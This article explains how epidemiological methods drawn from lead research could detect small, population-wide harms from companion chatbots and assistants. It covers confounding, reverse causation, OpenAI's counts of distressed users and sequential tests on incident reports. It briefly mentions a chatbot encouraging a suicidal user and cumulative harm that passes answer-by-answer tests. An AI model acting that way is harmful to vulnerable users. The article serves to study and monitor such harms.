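# Detecting slow, population-wide harms from deployed AI systems

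## What a slow, population-wide harm is and why it is hard to detect

A diffuse harm is small for each person but reaches so many people that the total matters. Leaded petrol caused such harm for much of the twentieth century. Researchers now ask whether widely used AI systems do too, chiefly companion chatbots (programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner), general assistants such as ChatGPT, and the recommendation feeds that choose what people see on social media. They worry about possible effects on thinking and social life, such as slightly less practice at working things out alone or somewhat fewer evenings with friends. People are unlikely to see a doctor about a loss that small, and could hardly tell it from the ordinary ups and downs of a year.

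The chatbot cases that reach newspapers and courts are mostly acute harms to identifiable people. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes two reported suicides in which the users had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months beforehand, and notes that the accounts do not establish causation. Such a case still gives an investigator a named person and a date to start from. A harm is diffuse when no one person's complete history would reveal it. Long use alone does not make a harm diffuse, since an acute harm can also follow months of conversation.

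AI safety researchers have begun to name parts of this problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" for danger that builds up through repeated everyday use, with no single event clearly at fault. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) defines "longitudinal effects" as those that grow, or only appear, as the period of use lengthens. According to *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a test that grades chatbot answers one at a time can pass every answer and still miss harm that accumulates across them, which the user may not notice either. These papers all describe what happens to a user over time, but even a perfect record of one user would not settle whether the chatbot caused the harm, because we cannot observe what would have happened to the same user without it.

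### Exposure, dose and the missing comparison

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the exposure. If a teenager has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year and now feels lonelier, the counterfactual is the same year without the chatbot, in which the teenager might have felt even lonelier. Nobody can observe that year, so every study design in this field is a way of finding a substitute for it.

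Exposure is contact with the suspected cause, and dose is the amount of that contact. For a chatbot, the dose could be hours per week, years of use, or how much a person confides, and the choice of measure can determine the result. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) tested whether people with smaller social networks rely more on chatbots. It found no link between network size and overall intensity of use, but people with smaller networks told the chatbot more about themselves (a coefficient of −0.10). A researcher who measured only intensity would have concluded that isolation plays no part.

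The lag is the delay between exposure and outcome. A ten-year-old who lets an assistant write every school essay may not suffer for it until their first job, and by then the assistant, the school and the job market will all have changed.

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both exposure and outcome, creating or distorting the link between them. A widower may start talking to a chatbot at night and may also become depressed, and the bereavement explains both. Researchers usually respond by measuring the third factor and comparing people who are alike on it. Research on lead exposure shows that they can adjust for too little or too much. An analysis that leaves out family poverty may attribute to lead the damage that poverty caused, and *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* warns that much of the lead literature has this weakness. Nevin (2000), in *How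 Lead Exposure Relates to Temporal Changes in IQ, Violent Crime*, quotes critics of the opposite error. Many studies of lead and IQ adjusted for a home-quality score that included cleanliness. Because household dust carried lead, this adjustment could remove part of the effect under study. A chatbot study that adjusts for time spent with friends would repeat the mistake if chatbots cause harm by displacing that time.

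In reverse causation, the outcome drives the exposure, as when lonely people turn to chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, but people who already see little of others have an obvious reason to seek a companion. It cites a 2026 study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn on how turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness "and vice versa", in the words of its title. Causation can run in both directions at once, which is harder to analyze than either direction alone.

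Researchers express the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a population. IQ tests have an SD of 15 points, so 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. If a loneliness scale had an SD of 10 points and a chatbot raised the average score by one point, the effect would also be 0.1 SD. On a normally distributed scale, a randomly chosen user would then score as lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. No clinician or teacher could notice a difference that small, and a simple randomised comparison would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

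### Why small shifts matter

An effect too small to see in individuals can still produce many cases, because it moves people who were just below a clinical threshold above it. Suppose depressive symptoms are normally distributed and 5% of people lie above the threshold, which places it 1.645 SD above the mean. If everybody's symptoms rise by 0.1 SD, the threshold is only 1.545 SD above the new mean, and the share of people above it is 1 − Φ(1.545), or about 6.1% (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). In a population of 100 million, that is 1.1 million more people above the threshold, an increase of more than a fifth. The proportional increase is larger for rarer conditions. If 1% of people were above a threshold before the shift, about 1.3% are above it afterwards.

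The calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, a strong assumption for chatbots. Suppose instead that nine people in ten are unaffected and the tenth moves by a full SD. The average shift is still 0.1 SD, but about 7.1% of the population is now above the threshold, an extra 2.1 million people. So even a perfect estimate of the average effect is not enough to work out how many people are harmed.

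In *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals* (2011), David Bellinger of Harvard Medical School did the corresponding calculation for lead with real exposure data. He multiplied the estimated IQ loss at each level of blood lead by the number of American children aged 0–5 at that level. The less exposed half lost only 0.37 points each, but there were 12.75 million of them, so together they lost 4.7 million points. The most exposed 2% lost 6.1 points each and 3.1 million in total. All 25.5 million children together lost about 23 million points, an average of 0.9 points (0.06 SD) per child. That total is roughly four times the figure for traumatic brain injury, although a single brain injury lowers a child's IQ far more.

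Bellinger offers these as rough estimates, and the total depends on a somewhat doubtful assumption. The slope comes from children with blood lead above 2.4 micrograms per decilitre, but the calculation applies it all the way down to zero, and most of the children were in that lower range. A more recent and more dramatic estimate also depends on earlier work. McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2025), in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population*, calculate that leaded petrol raised the US population's liability to mental illness by 0.13 SD and produced 151 million excess mental disorders. They say this holds only if the published links between lead and symptoms are causal. Multiplying a small effect per person by a whole population gives a large total, so a small bias in that effect can produce a large error.

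A harm is also hard to detect when nearly everyone is exposed to its cause. According to Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged american mental health* (2024), McFarland and colleagues found that essentially everyone born in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s was exposed to harmful levels of lead from car exhaust. If a whole generation has much the same exposure, comparisons within it will mostly identify people who were more susceptible for other reasons. To detect the effect of the shared exposure, researchers need to find a place or period with less of it.

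### The lead-crime hypothesis

The most ambitious claim about lead is the lead-crime hypothesis, which holds that childhood exposure to lead raised crime about two decades later and that cleaner petrol then helped bring crime down. The American record broadly fits this. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *The Impact of Childhood Lead Exposure on Adult Crime* (2008), which summarises work by the economist Jessica Wolpaw Reyes, reports that violent crime rose 83% between 1972 and 1992 and then fell 34% in ten years. The average blood lead of young children fell from 15.0 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 1.9 around the turn of the century.

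In the proposed chain, infants crawl through lead dust from exhaust or old paint and swallow it when they put their hands in their mouths (Nevin, 2007, *Understanding international crime trends*). The barrier between blood and brain is incomplete until about the age of three, and lead chemically resembles the calcium that growing nerve cells need. Once in the brain, lead damages myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and impedes development more generally. The proposed results are lower IQ, more aggression and weaker impulse control.

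How behaviour then leads to crime is less settled. *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, by Higney, Hanley and Moro, sets out several routes from the earlier literature. Aggression would lead mainly to violent crime. Poor schooling leaves people with less to lose, so it should lead more to theft and burglary. Weak self-control could raise either kind of crime. There is separate evidence for the early links, but it does not show how strong the whole chain is. If a chain had three links, each with a correlation of 0.3, and there were no other path, the correlation from end to end would be 0.027.

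Rick Nevin's original argument for a large effect relied on the low end of the IQ distribution. In an illustrative table, Nevin raised the IQ of the lowest-scoring 30% of a population by six points and calculated that violent crime would fall from 2,550 to 1,700 per 100,000 people. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on assuming that low scores cause the higher rate of imprisonment among men who have them, and that assumption is a large part of what critics dispute.

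Nevin found the best statistical fit when violent crime lagged petrol lead by 23 years, roughly the time from infancy to the peak age of violent offending. If the same lag applied to chatbots, researchers would not see the effect on infants born in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, until 2045.

Estimates of how much lead contributed to changes in US crime vary widely. Nevin reported that petrol lead explained 90% of the variation in US violent crime from 1964 to 1998. That figure measures how closely the lead and crime curves match, but others have restated it as up to 90% of the fall in crime. Higney (2023) pooled 24 studies in *Life Unleaded* and attributed 7–28% of the fall in US homicide to lead.

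### Ambient and personal exposure to AI

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) try to apply the methods of pollution research to AI. They start from the distinction between the pollution in a city's air and the amount a given resident breathes in. Personal AI exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure reaches people through their surroundings, whether or not they use AI. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still read a feed that an algorithm arranged, or wait in an emergency department where an algorithm chose the order of patients.

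In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43% can still be exposed to it in other ways, so they are not a fully unexposed comparison group.

Standard methods for estimating causal effects assume that one person's outcome does not depend on another person's exposure, and that the exposure is the same for everyone who gets it. AI breaks the first assumption, a problem called interference. Parikh and colleagues are thinking of feeds, where one person's clicks change what their friends see, but the same could happen offline. Suppose chatbots make users 0.10 SD lonelier and, because the users go out less, make their friends who don't use chatbots 0.06 SD lonelier. Comparing users with these friends would show a difference of only 0.04 SD, which misses more than half of the harm to the users and all of the harm to the friends.

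The second assumption fails because the "treatment" has many versions. Two students may each spend an hour a day with the same chatbot, one to revise chemistry and the other for a simulated romance, and the system adjusts its replies to each. An average effect near zero could then mean that the chatbot affected neither student, or that one gained about as much as the other lost.

The exposure also changes whenever a company updates its model. A study that follows people for a year may start with one system and finish with another, and Parikh and colleagues point out that newer models have since surpassed those used in the most rigorous experiments. But a sudden change in a model or its safety filters can also serve as a natural experiment.

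The paper offers a research agenda, with data on who uses AI but no estimate of how it affects anyone's health. It also acknowledges that its central distinction blurs in practice, since a person scrolling through a curated health feed is both choosing to look and subject to the curation. Even so, it is a useful corrective to studies that assume people who don't use a chatbot are unaffected by AI.

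### Where the comparison with lead breaks down

Unlike lead, which has no known safe level and benefits nobody who has it in their blood, AI may help people, sometimes the same people it harms. Parikh and colleagues expect that the dose-response relation may change direction, with benefits at moderate use and damage at the extremes. A researcher who fits a straight line to such data could find no effect, and a regulator who removed the exposure would also remove the benefits.

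Chatbot users choose how much they use the system, and its responses may alter how much they use it next. Reverse causation is therefore a bigger threat here than it was for lead, since infants did not choose how much lead they swallowed. In their outline of a study of adolescent depression, Parikh and colleagues list the possibility that depression-prone teenagers seek out chatbot support.

Researchers studying lead could also compare neighbourhoods, because some got much more of it than others. According to Nevin, about 10% of the lead from traffic settled within 100 metres of the road and 55% within 20 kilometres. A model update, by contrast, reaches millions of people at once wherever they live.

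The most practical difference between lead and AI is that no blood test measures exposure to AI. American doctors can compare a child's blood lead with a national reference value, which *Blood Lead Concentrations and Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms in Childhood* gives as 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. The average child of the late 1970s had 15.0 micrograms per decilitre, more than four times the level that now marks the top 2.5% of children. Lead in blood has a half-life of only 30 days, but teeth and bones preserve evidence of exposure for much longer. The nearest equivalents for AI are people's recollections, which are unreliable for digital habits, and usage logs, which belong to the companies whose products are suspected of causing harm.

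## Case reports, usage logs and surveys

Much of the public evidence on chatbots and mental health has no comparison group. Clinicians and journalists describe individual users, companies count distressed users in their own logs, and pollsters ask how many people use chatbots for support. Such evidence can show that something happens and roughly how often, but it rarely shows whether the chatbot made it more likely.

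### Case reports

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* mentions clinicians' concern about "AI-induced psychosis", in which users reportedly develop psychosis-like symptoms through interactions with AI tools. The term implies that AI use caused the symptoms, but a case report would have to establish that.

Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, with or without chatbots, that would be 200,000 of those users a year, or nearly 4,000 a week. Almost all of them would have used ChatGPT shortly before they fell ill. A newspaper could therefore collect hundreds of accurate accounts even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.

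The case that a drug caused a symptom is stronger if the symptom fades when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it, so doctors check for both. This test works less well for chatbots, because someone in a psychotic episode may stop using one only when family or doctors step in, and then treatment could explain the recovery. Delusions about the chatbot itself are weaker evidence than they seem, because the chatbot may have shaped the delusions in an illness that would have developed anyway. People with psychosis had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed. Similarly, a person who talks to a companion chatbot for weeks before a suicide may have sought it out because they were already suicidal.

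Case reports are still useful for finding hazards. A transcript records exactly how the chatbot replied, and a company that finds its product encouraging a suicidal user doesn't need to know how common such cases are before fixing the product.

### Company counts and the missing denominator

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures on distressed users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI published only percentages, but with 800 million weekly users, they imply 1.2 million people with possible signs of suicidal planning or intent and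 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These large numbers are a good reason to care how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. But they don't show whether it causes such crises, which would require knowing how many of the same users would have been suicidal that week without it.

If that figure were 1%, or 8 million people, the 1.2 million would be the 15% of them who mentioned it to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT then raised the true rate to 1.1%, an extra 800,000 people, and 15% of suicidal users still mentioned it, the share in the logs would rise from 0.15% to 0.165%. The share would rise by the same amount if ChatGPT harmed nobody and users became slightly more willing to confide in it (16.5% instead of 15%).

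Existing surveys of suicidal thoughts don't provide a comparable baseline for OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain et al., 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which 20.4% of US high-school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% had attempted it. The difference between 20.4% and 0.15% isn't evidence that ChatGPT protects people, because the CDC asked teenagers about their thoughts, whereas OpenAI counted users of all ages who wrote something explicit about suicide to a chatbot in a single week.

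The 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI notes that for a disease affecting one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and that it has to tolerate some false positives from its own detection system. Its post gives no error rates for the system. If, for example, 0.1% of users were at risk, and the system caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.06% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of users, and two in five of those would be false alarms.

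The baseline matters less if the count is repeated every year to track change, but the measurements have to be comparable. As with the clinical thresholds discussed earlier, a small shift across all users would show up clearly in the count. On a normal distribution, a rise of 0.1 SD in every user's emotional attachment would take the share above OpenAI's threshold from 0.15% to about 0.21%. A slightly broader definition of attachment could have the same effect, and OpenAI warns that its tools will evolve and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

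OpenAI also reports that a model update cut undesired responses by 65–80% across these areas. This figure measures the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI did not publish evidence on whether users fared better as a result.

Further analysis of usage logs cannot supply the missing baseline. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects from platform data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Logs can separate heavy users from light ones, but distress may have caused the heavy use. Logs begin when someone first uses the service, so they don't show how that person was doing before, and they end when the person leaves, whether because they recovered or because they got worse. They also omit people who never signed up, and even those people may have some ambient exposure.

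### Finding patterns in incident reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem. A trial with a few thousand participants will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 100,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a product. In the United States, reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration run together. Reporting is voluntary for patients but required for manufacturers and health professionals. Regulators look for patterns across reports, so nobody has to prove that a vaccine caused any one patient's illness. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for the same approach to AI and notes that many reporting systems never deliberately aggregate the reports they receive.

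*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes aggregating reports by testing for subgroups that file more than their share. If teenage boys are 5% of a chatbot's users but 10% of the people who report that it harmed them, they are over-represented by a factor of two. The test checks whether μ > βμ⁰, where μ is a group's share of reports, μ⁰ is its share of all users, and β is a threshold that whoever runs the database chooses in advance.

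Anyone who reruns an ordinary significance test after each new report will eventually get a false alarm. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm however many times it is checked. The version that Dai and colleagues found to be the best compromise treats each report as a bet that a group is over-represented. The stake starts at 1, and each report multiplies it by 1 + λ(x − βμ⁰), where x is 1 if the reporter belongs to the group and 0 if not, μ⁰ is the group's baseline share, and λ is the size of the bet, which the algorithm adjusts as reports arrive. If the group is over-represented by no more than a factor of β, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, flagging any group whose stake reaches 290 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

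A group may be over-represented in reports because its members complain more, not because they are harmed more. Dai and colleagues therefore need to assume that no group's reporting rate, meaning reports per person actually harmed, is more than b times the population average. A flagged group's true risk is then at least β/b times the average, where β is the degree of over-representation needed to flag a group. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. But if a news story about teenagers led their parents to report harm at twice the average rate, b would be 2 and the lower bound would fall to 0.875, so teenagers could be safer than average.

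Estimating the absolute rate of harm requires two more quantities, t and f, which cannot be determined from reports alone. They are the reporting rates of harmed and unharmed members of the group, each divided by the population's average reporting rate. If t is larger than f, the share of the group that suffered harm is at least (β − f)/(t − f). For β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group was harmed. If f is 1.5 instead, the lower bound is zero.

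Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran the betting test on the 2021 reports in the order they arrived, with β = 2. It flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on March 23, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on May 8. This was quick, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In reality, a series of individual case studies first raised the suspicion.

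In a second trial, the researchers used mortgage applications with known disparities and simulated who would report. Under most assumptions about who reported, the flagged groups did have a high risk of refusal despite healthy finances, often 1.6 or 1.7 times the average. But when applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, the fastest version of the test, at β = 1.6, flagged groups whose mean risk was only 1.05 times the average.

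This kind of monitoring is much better suited to vaccines than to chatbots. Health authorities record how many people of each age and sex received a dose, whereas only the chatbot company knows who its users are. Each vaccine dose has a date and a fixed formula, and doctors can confirm a diagnosis of myocarditis. Dai and colleagues cite a benchmark of at most two expected myocarditis cases per million doses, but there is no comparable benchmark for how many chatbot users would be expected to become lonelier in a given month.

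The test can also miss diffuse harm because it compares each group with the average user. If a chatbot made every group lonelier by the same amount, and all groups were equally likely to report it, each group's share of reports would match its share of users and the test would flag no group. People can also report only a harm they have noticed and blamed on the chatbot, and few would do that for a slight loss of company over several years.

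### Surveys of use

Surveys can at least include people who don't use chatbots, but their results vary widely, even on how many people use chatbots for mental health support.

*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7% of 24,132 students in England had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* puts the figure at one in four among nearly 11,000 children aged 13–17 in England and Wales, about nine times as high.

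The wording probably explains a good part of the gap. Okechukwu and colleagues point out that many surveys ask how people use AI and list mental health support as one of the uses. Theirs asked where students had gone for mental health support, and listed AI platforms alongside websites, friends and specialist services. A student who complained to ChatGPT about a break-up might well say yes to the first kind of question and no to the second. The samples also differed. More than half of the students in the 2.7% survey were in the school years for ages 11–14, and most of the schools were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, which had not been chosen at random.

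American figures lie in between. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, asked people aged 12–21 whether they had ever sought advice or help from generative AI "when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", which includes many people who were having an ordinary bad day. The share who said yes rose from 13.1% in February and March 2025 to 19.2% by November, so survey results can be out of date by the time they are published.

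Among adults, the results depend at least as much on who is surveyed. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of British adults had used a chatbot to support their "mental health or wellbeing", including 64% of those aged 25–34 and 15% of those aged 55 and over. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found 40% among first-year applied psychology students, and cites figures of 5% for American students in early 2024 and 49% for American adults with a past or present mental health condition. Some surveys count only people who already use chatbots. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* cites a survey of adult chatbot users in which 10% sought emotional support and 4% companionship. If about 57% of adults use generative AI, as in the survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, that 10%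 would be under 6% of all adults.

These discrepancies matter for research on harm because they determine who ends up in the comparison group. If 25% of teenagers used chatbots for support but a strict question identified only 2.7% as users, nearly 23% of the supposed non-users would be users too. If this use made teenagers 0.10 SD lonelier, the measured difference would then shrink to about 0.08 SD. The bias could also go the other way. Teenagers who describe their chats as mental health support are probably more troubled than those who don't, which would make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

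The English data show some sign of this. After adjusting for other characteristics, Okechukwu and colleagues found that students who often felt lonely had 1.58 times the odds of using AI for support, and that the odds were 1.46 times as high for each additional standard deviation of depression and anxiety symptoms. The survey questioned each student only once, so it can't rule out reverse causation. Of the students who used AI for support, 92.1% had also sought support elsewhere, which suggests that many were looking for help in general.

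### Why rare harms are easier to catch

A harm is easiest to find without a comparison group when it is rare, sudden and distinctive. If doctors expect two cases of myocarditis per million vaccine doses and see 22, they can be fairly confident that the vaccine caused most of them, even though there are only 20 extra cases per million doses.

Depression is much harder to detect. One in seven secondary school students in England meets the threshold for clinical depression, according to the University of Oxford's *OxWell Student Survey*. Among a million students, that is about 143,000. If all million used a chatbot that raised the rate by half a percentage point, it would cause 5,000 extra cases. That is 250 times as many as in the vaccine example, but only about one in 30 of the depressed students. Their symptoms would look like those of the other depressed students, most of whom would have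 used the chatbot just as much.

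## Population trends and comparisons between places

Official statistics cover whole populations, including people who never use the technology in question, and many go back decades. Unlike usage logs, they allow a comparison with the same country before the exposure arrived. The case for lead as a major cause of crime began with this kind of comparison. As VerBruggen (2021) recounts in *Lead and Crime*, the lead content of American petrol rose from the 1940s until about 1970 and fell to nearly zero by the end of the 1980s. Violent crime recorded by police rose and fell in a similar pattern a little more than 20 years later.

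### Sliding one curve along another

In the 2000 paper, Nevin compared the lead used per person in American petrol each year with crime rates at every lag from 15 to 28 years, and kept the lag with the best fit. For violent crime, this was the 23-year lag mentioned earlier, at which lead and teenage unemployment together accounted for 90% of the variation (an R² of 0.90). The fit for murder was weaker, with an R² of 0.60 at a lag of 18 years.

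Two series that each rise and fall once can have an R² of 0.90 even if they are unrelated. For example, if one series climbs in a straight line to a peak and drops back in a straight line, and another traces half a sine wave over the same number of years, R² is 0.96 when their peaks are aligned. A researcher who tries 14 lags and keeps the best is aligning the series in the same way. Ordinary significance tests don't protect against this, because they treat the 39 annual crime rates from 1960 to 1998 as independent observations. Each year's rate was close to the previous year's, so the American record is closer to one observation of a rise and fall than to 39 separate ones.

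Nevin applied the same method to pregnancy among unmarried girls aged 15–17, adding a variable for the legalisation of abortion. The fit was 0.96, even better than for crime. Nevin took this as further support, since lower IQ could plausibly contribute to both. A sceptic would reply that many social trends rose and fell in late twentieth-century America, and that the method would have linked lead to most of them.

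The choice of lag was partly constrained, because Nevin predicted that it should match the age of offenders, given that lead does its damage in early childhood. This is a real test, but it is easy to pass. For murder, the most common age at arrest varied between 18 and 23 over the period and the median age between 23 and 29, so 11 of the 14 lags would have matched one or the other.

### Nine countries

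Another country provides a new test only if its lead curve had different timing. In a 2007 paper, Nevin extended the comparison to nine rich countries, with 309 country-years of data, and tried lags from 5 to 45 years. A lag of 19 years gave the best overall fit for recorded crime, most of it theft and burglary. At that lag, R² for individual countries ranged from 0.63 in Australia to 0.95 in Britain.

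In the 1990s, violent crime fell steeply in the United States while it rose in Britain and across Europe. Nevin argued that this difference supports the hypothesis that lead exposure increases crime. Petrol lead peaked earlier in the United States than in most other countries, so American crime should have fallen first. The American crime rate was 22% above the French rate in 1980 and 39% below it in 2001. Something that happened everywhere at once can't explain this reversal.

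The best-fitting lag for Australia was 26 years, although arrests for theft and burglary peak between the ages of 15 and 20. Nevin writes that including unemployment had no substantive effect on the lead estimates, but it reduced the coefficient for France from 176 to 28, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and reduced the one for West Germany by more than half. Nevin estimated most of the blood lead figures from petrol use and anchored them to each country's blood surveys.

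Murder rates in West Germany were unrelated to earlier average lead levels, and those in Australia were slightly lower when earlier exposure had been higher. Nevin suggests that murder depends on severe poisoning, which was probably rare in West Germany because the war had destroyed so much old housing with lead paint. That may be right, but Nevin is guessing how rare severe poisoning was among West German children without having measured it.

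To argue that the link between lead and burglary isn't a coincidence, Nevin points out that no country shows it at lags under 10 years or over 38. But two unrelated trends that each rise and then fall would also match only at lags that line up their peaks. The reversals between countries are much better evidence, provided that police records measured crime consistently.

### When the records disagree

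Trends in American police records may not match trends in crime. The FBI's national figures come from police departments, which can count only the crimes they hear about. Since 1973, a separate national survey has asked households what crimes they experienced, whether or not they told the police. In *When Choice of Data Matters*, Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer (2016) compared the two sources for 1973–2012 and found similar long-term trends in robbery, burglary and car theft. But from 1973 to the mid-1980s, police records of rape and aggravated assault rose consistently while the survey rates generally fell. In an earlier comparison that they cite, the correlation between the two sources was 0.83 for robbery and 0.02 for aggravated assault.

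To decide whether to trust the survey or the police figures, Lauritsen and colleagues compared both with homicide data, which health authorities record independently of the police. The survey's trend in serious violence was closer to the homicide trend. They then repeated Nevin's comparison using the 23-year lag. Lead matched the police figures but not the survey or homicide data, and they concluded that the link with serious violence was "likely to be an artifact".

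Police can record more violence even if there isn't more of it. VerBruggen mentions computers, emergency call systems and changing attitudes to violence against women as reasons. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes part of the rise in recorded violence between 1973 and 1992 to increased police productivity. Police records and the survey can still conflict over short periods. From 2021 to 2022, violent crime fell by 2% in police records but rose by 75% in the survey. The difference is partly due to the survey assigning crimes to the year of the interview.

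This objection seriously weakens the original American graph, but not the whole case for lead. Both sources show violence falling after 1993. The survey began in 1973, so it can't be used to check whether the increase that police recorded in the 1960s was real. Lauritsen and colleagues used lags of 22 and 23 years, whereas Nevin's best fit for murder was at 18 years. However, allowing each crime its own lag would bring back the flexibility that makes a good fit so easy to find.

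### Australian suburbs, states and nation

Studying smaller areas gives researchers more trends to compare. In *The relationship between atmospheric lead emissions and aggressive crime*, Taylor, Forbes and colleagues (2016) studied six suburbs in New South Wales with long records of airborne lead. They compared each year's lead level with the assault rate 15–24 years later. The lag that fit best was 21 years, for which they had 98 suburb-years of data. After they adjusted for age structure, education and income, lead accounted for 29.8% of the variance in assault rates, and each extra microgram per cubic metre was associated with 163 more assaults per 100,000 people.

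They also looked at fraud, which isn't an impulsive crime, and lead never accounted for more than 5.5% of the variance in fraud. If the explanation were some general change in policing or poverty, fraud might have followed lead too. This check is easy to do, and a chatbot study could use an outcome that chatbots shouldn't affect, such as hay fever.

But the comparison covered only six suburbs, and the two most polluted were smelter towns where fewer than 30% of residents had finished secondary school, compared with over 70% in two of the Sydney suburbs. The result also depended heavily on the lag. Before adjustment, lead accounted for 29% of the variance with a lag of 22 years but only 5% with a lag of 23. If lead affected people who offend at any age from 15 to 24, its effect shouldn't drop so sharply when the lag changes by one year.

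The results were less consistent over larger areas. In New South Wales and Victoria, petrol lead emissions accounted for 34.6% and 32.6% of the variance in deaths by assault 18 years later. For Australia as a whole the figure was 7%, and in the sparsely populated states and territories the correlation was negative. Taylor and colleagues argue that the effects weaken over larger areas. This is plausible, since someone on a remote farm breathes in little of a state's exhaust. A study with only national data would have found only a weak relationship.

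Nobody knows whether the people who committed the assaults were the ones who had breathed the lead. The police figures record where each assault happened, not where the offender grew up. In one suburb, Rozelle, nearly half of the residents in 2011 had lived in a different area five years earlier.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring what holds for individuals from a pattern among places or groups. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to show how misleading this can be. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, so the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was +0.118 among individuals. But among states the correlation was −0.526, meaning that states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. A researcher with only the state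 figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born. The state correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate.

Even when a comparison between places gets the direction of a relationship right, it can get the size badly wrong. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to be illiterate, and Robinson found that the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among the nine census divisions. Correlations tend to grow as analysts merge small areas into larger ones, because averages leave out the variation among people within each area.

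The same thing could happen with chatbots. Suppose researchers record weekly chatbot use and loneliness for three people in each of three towns.

| Town | Hours of use | Loneliness scores | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6 | 21, 20, 19 | 4 hours, 20 points |
| B | 6, 8, 10 | 25, 24, 23 | 8 hours, 24 points |
| C | 10, 12, 14 | 29, 28, 27 | 12 hours, 28 points |

Average loneliness is one point higher in towns for each extra hour of average chatbot use, but within every town, people score half a point lower for each extra hour they use chatbots. This could happen if town C has many young people who moved there alone for work, and who are lonelier and use chatbots more than the residents of town A, while chatbots ease loneliness among the heaviest users in each town.

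Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. To calculate it, multiply each person's distance from the average hours by their distance from the average loneliness, and then average the products. It splits exactly into two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the town averages + average covariance within towns

28/3 = 32/3 + (−4/3)

Dividing the total by the variance of hours, 40/3, gives a slope of +0.7 for all nine people. So heavier users would seem lonelier even in a survey of individuals, unless the researchers separated differences between towns from differences within them.

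The slope within towns may also be wrong, since reverse causation could distort it. If chatbots draw people away from the clubs and pubs that everyone relies on, people who don't use chatbots will be lonelier too. Comparing neighbours would miss this effect because they live in the same town, but comparing towns could detect it. Group data can therefore capture part of a diffuse harm that individual data leave out.

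Comparisons between places are hard to interpret because places also differ in other ways. Nevin compared 124 American cities and found that estimated lead paint poisoning in 1970 predicted murder rates in 1985–1994. This association was no longer statistically significant after he adjusted for the Black share of each city's population. That result doesn't rule out an effect of lead, because Black children had much higher exposure to it, so the adjustment may have removed part of its effect. It is very hard to tell whether it did from city-level data alone.

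### Teenage mental health and smartphones

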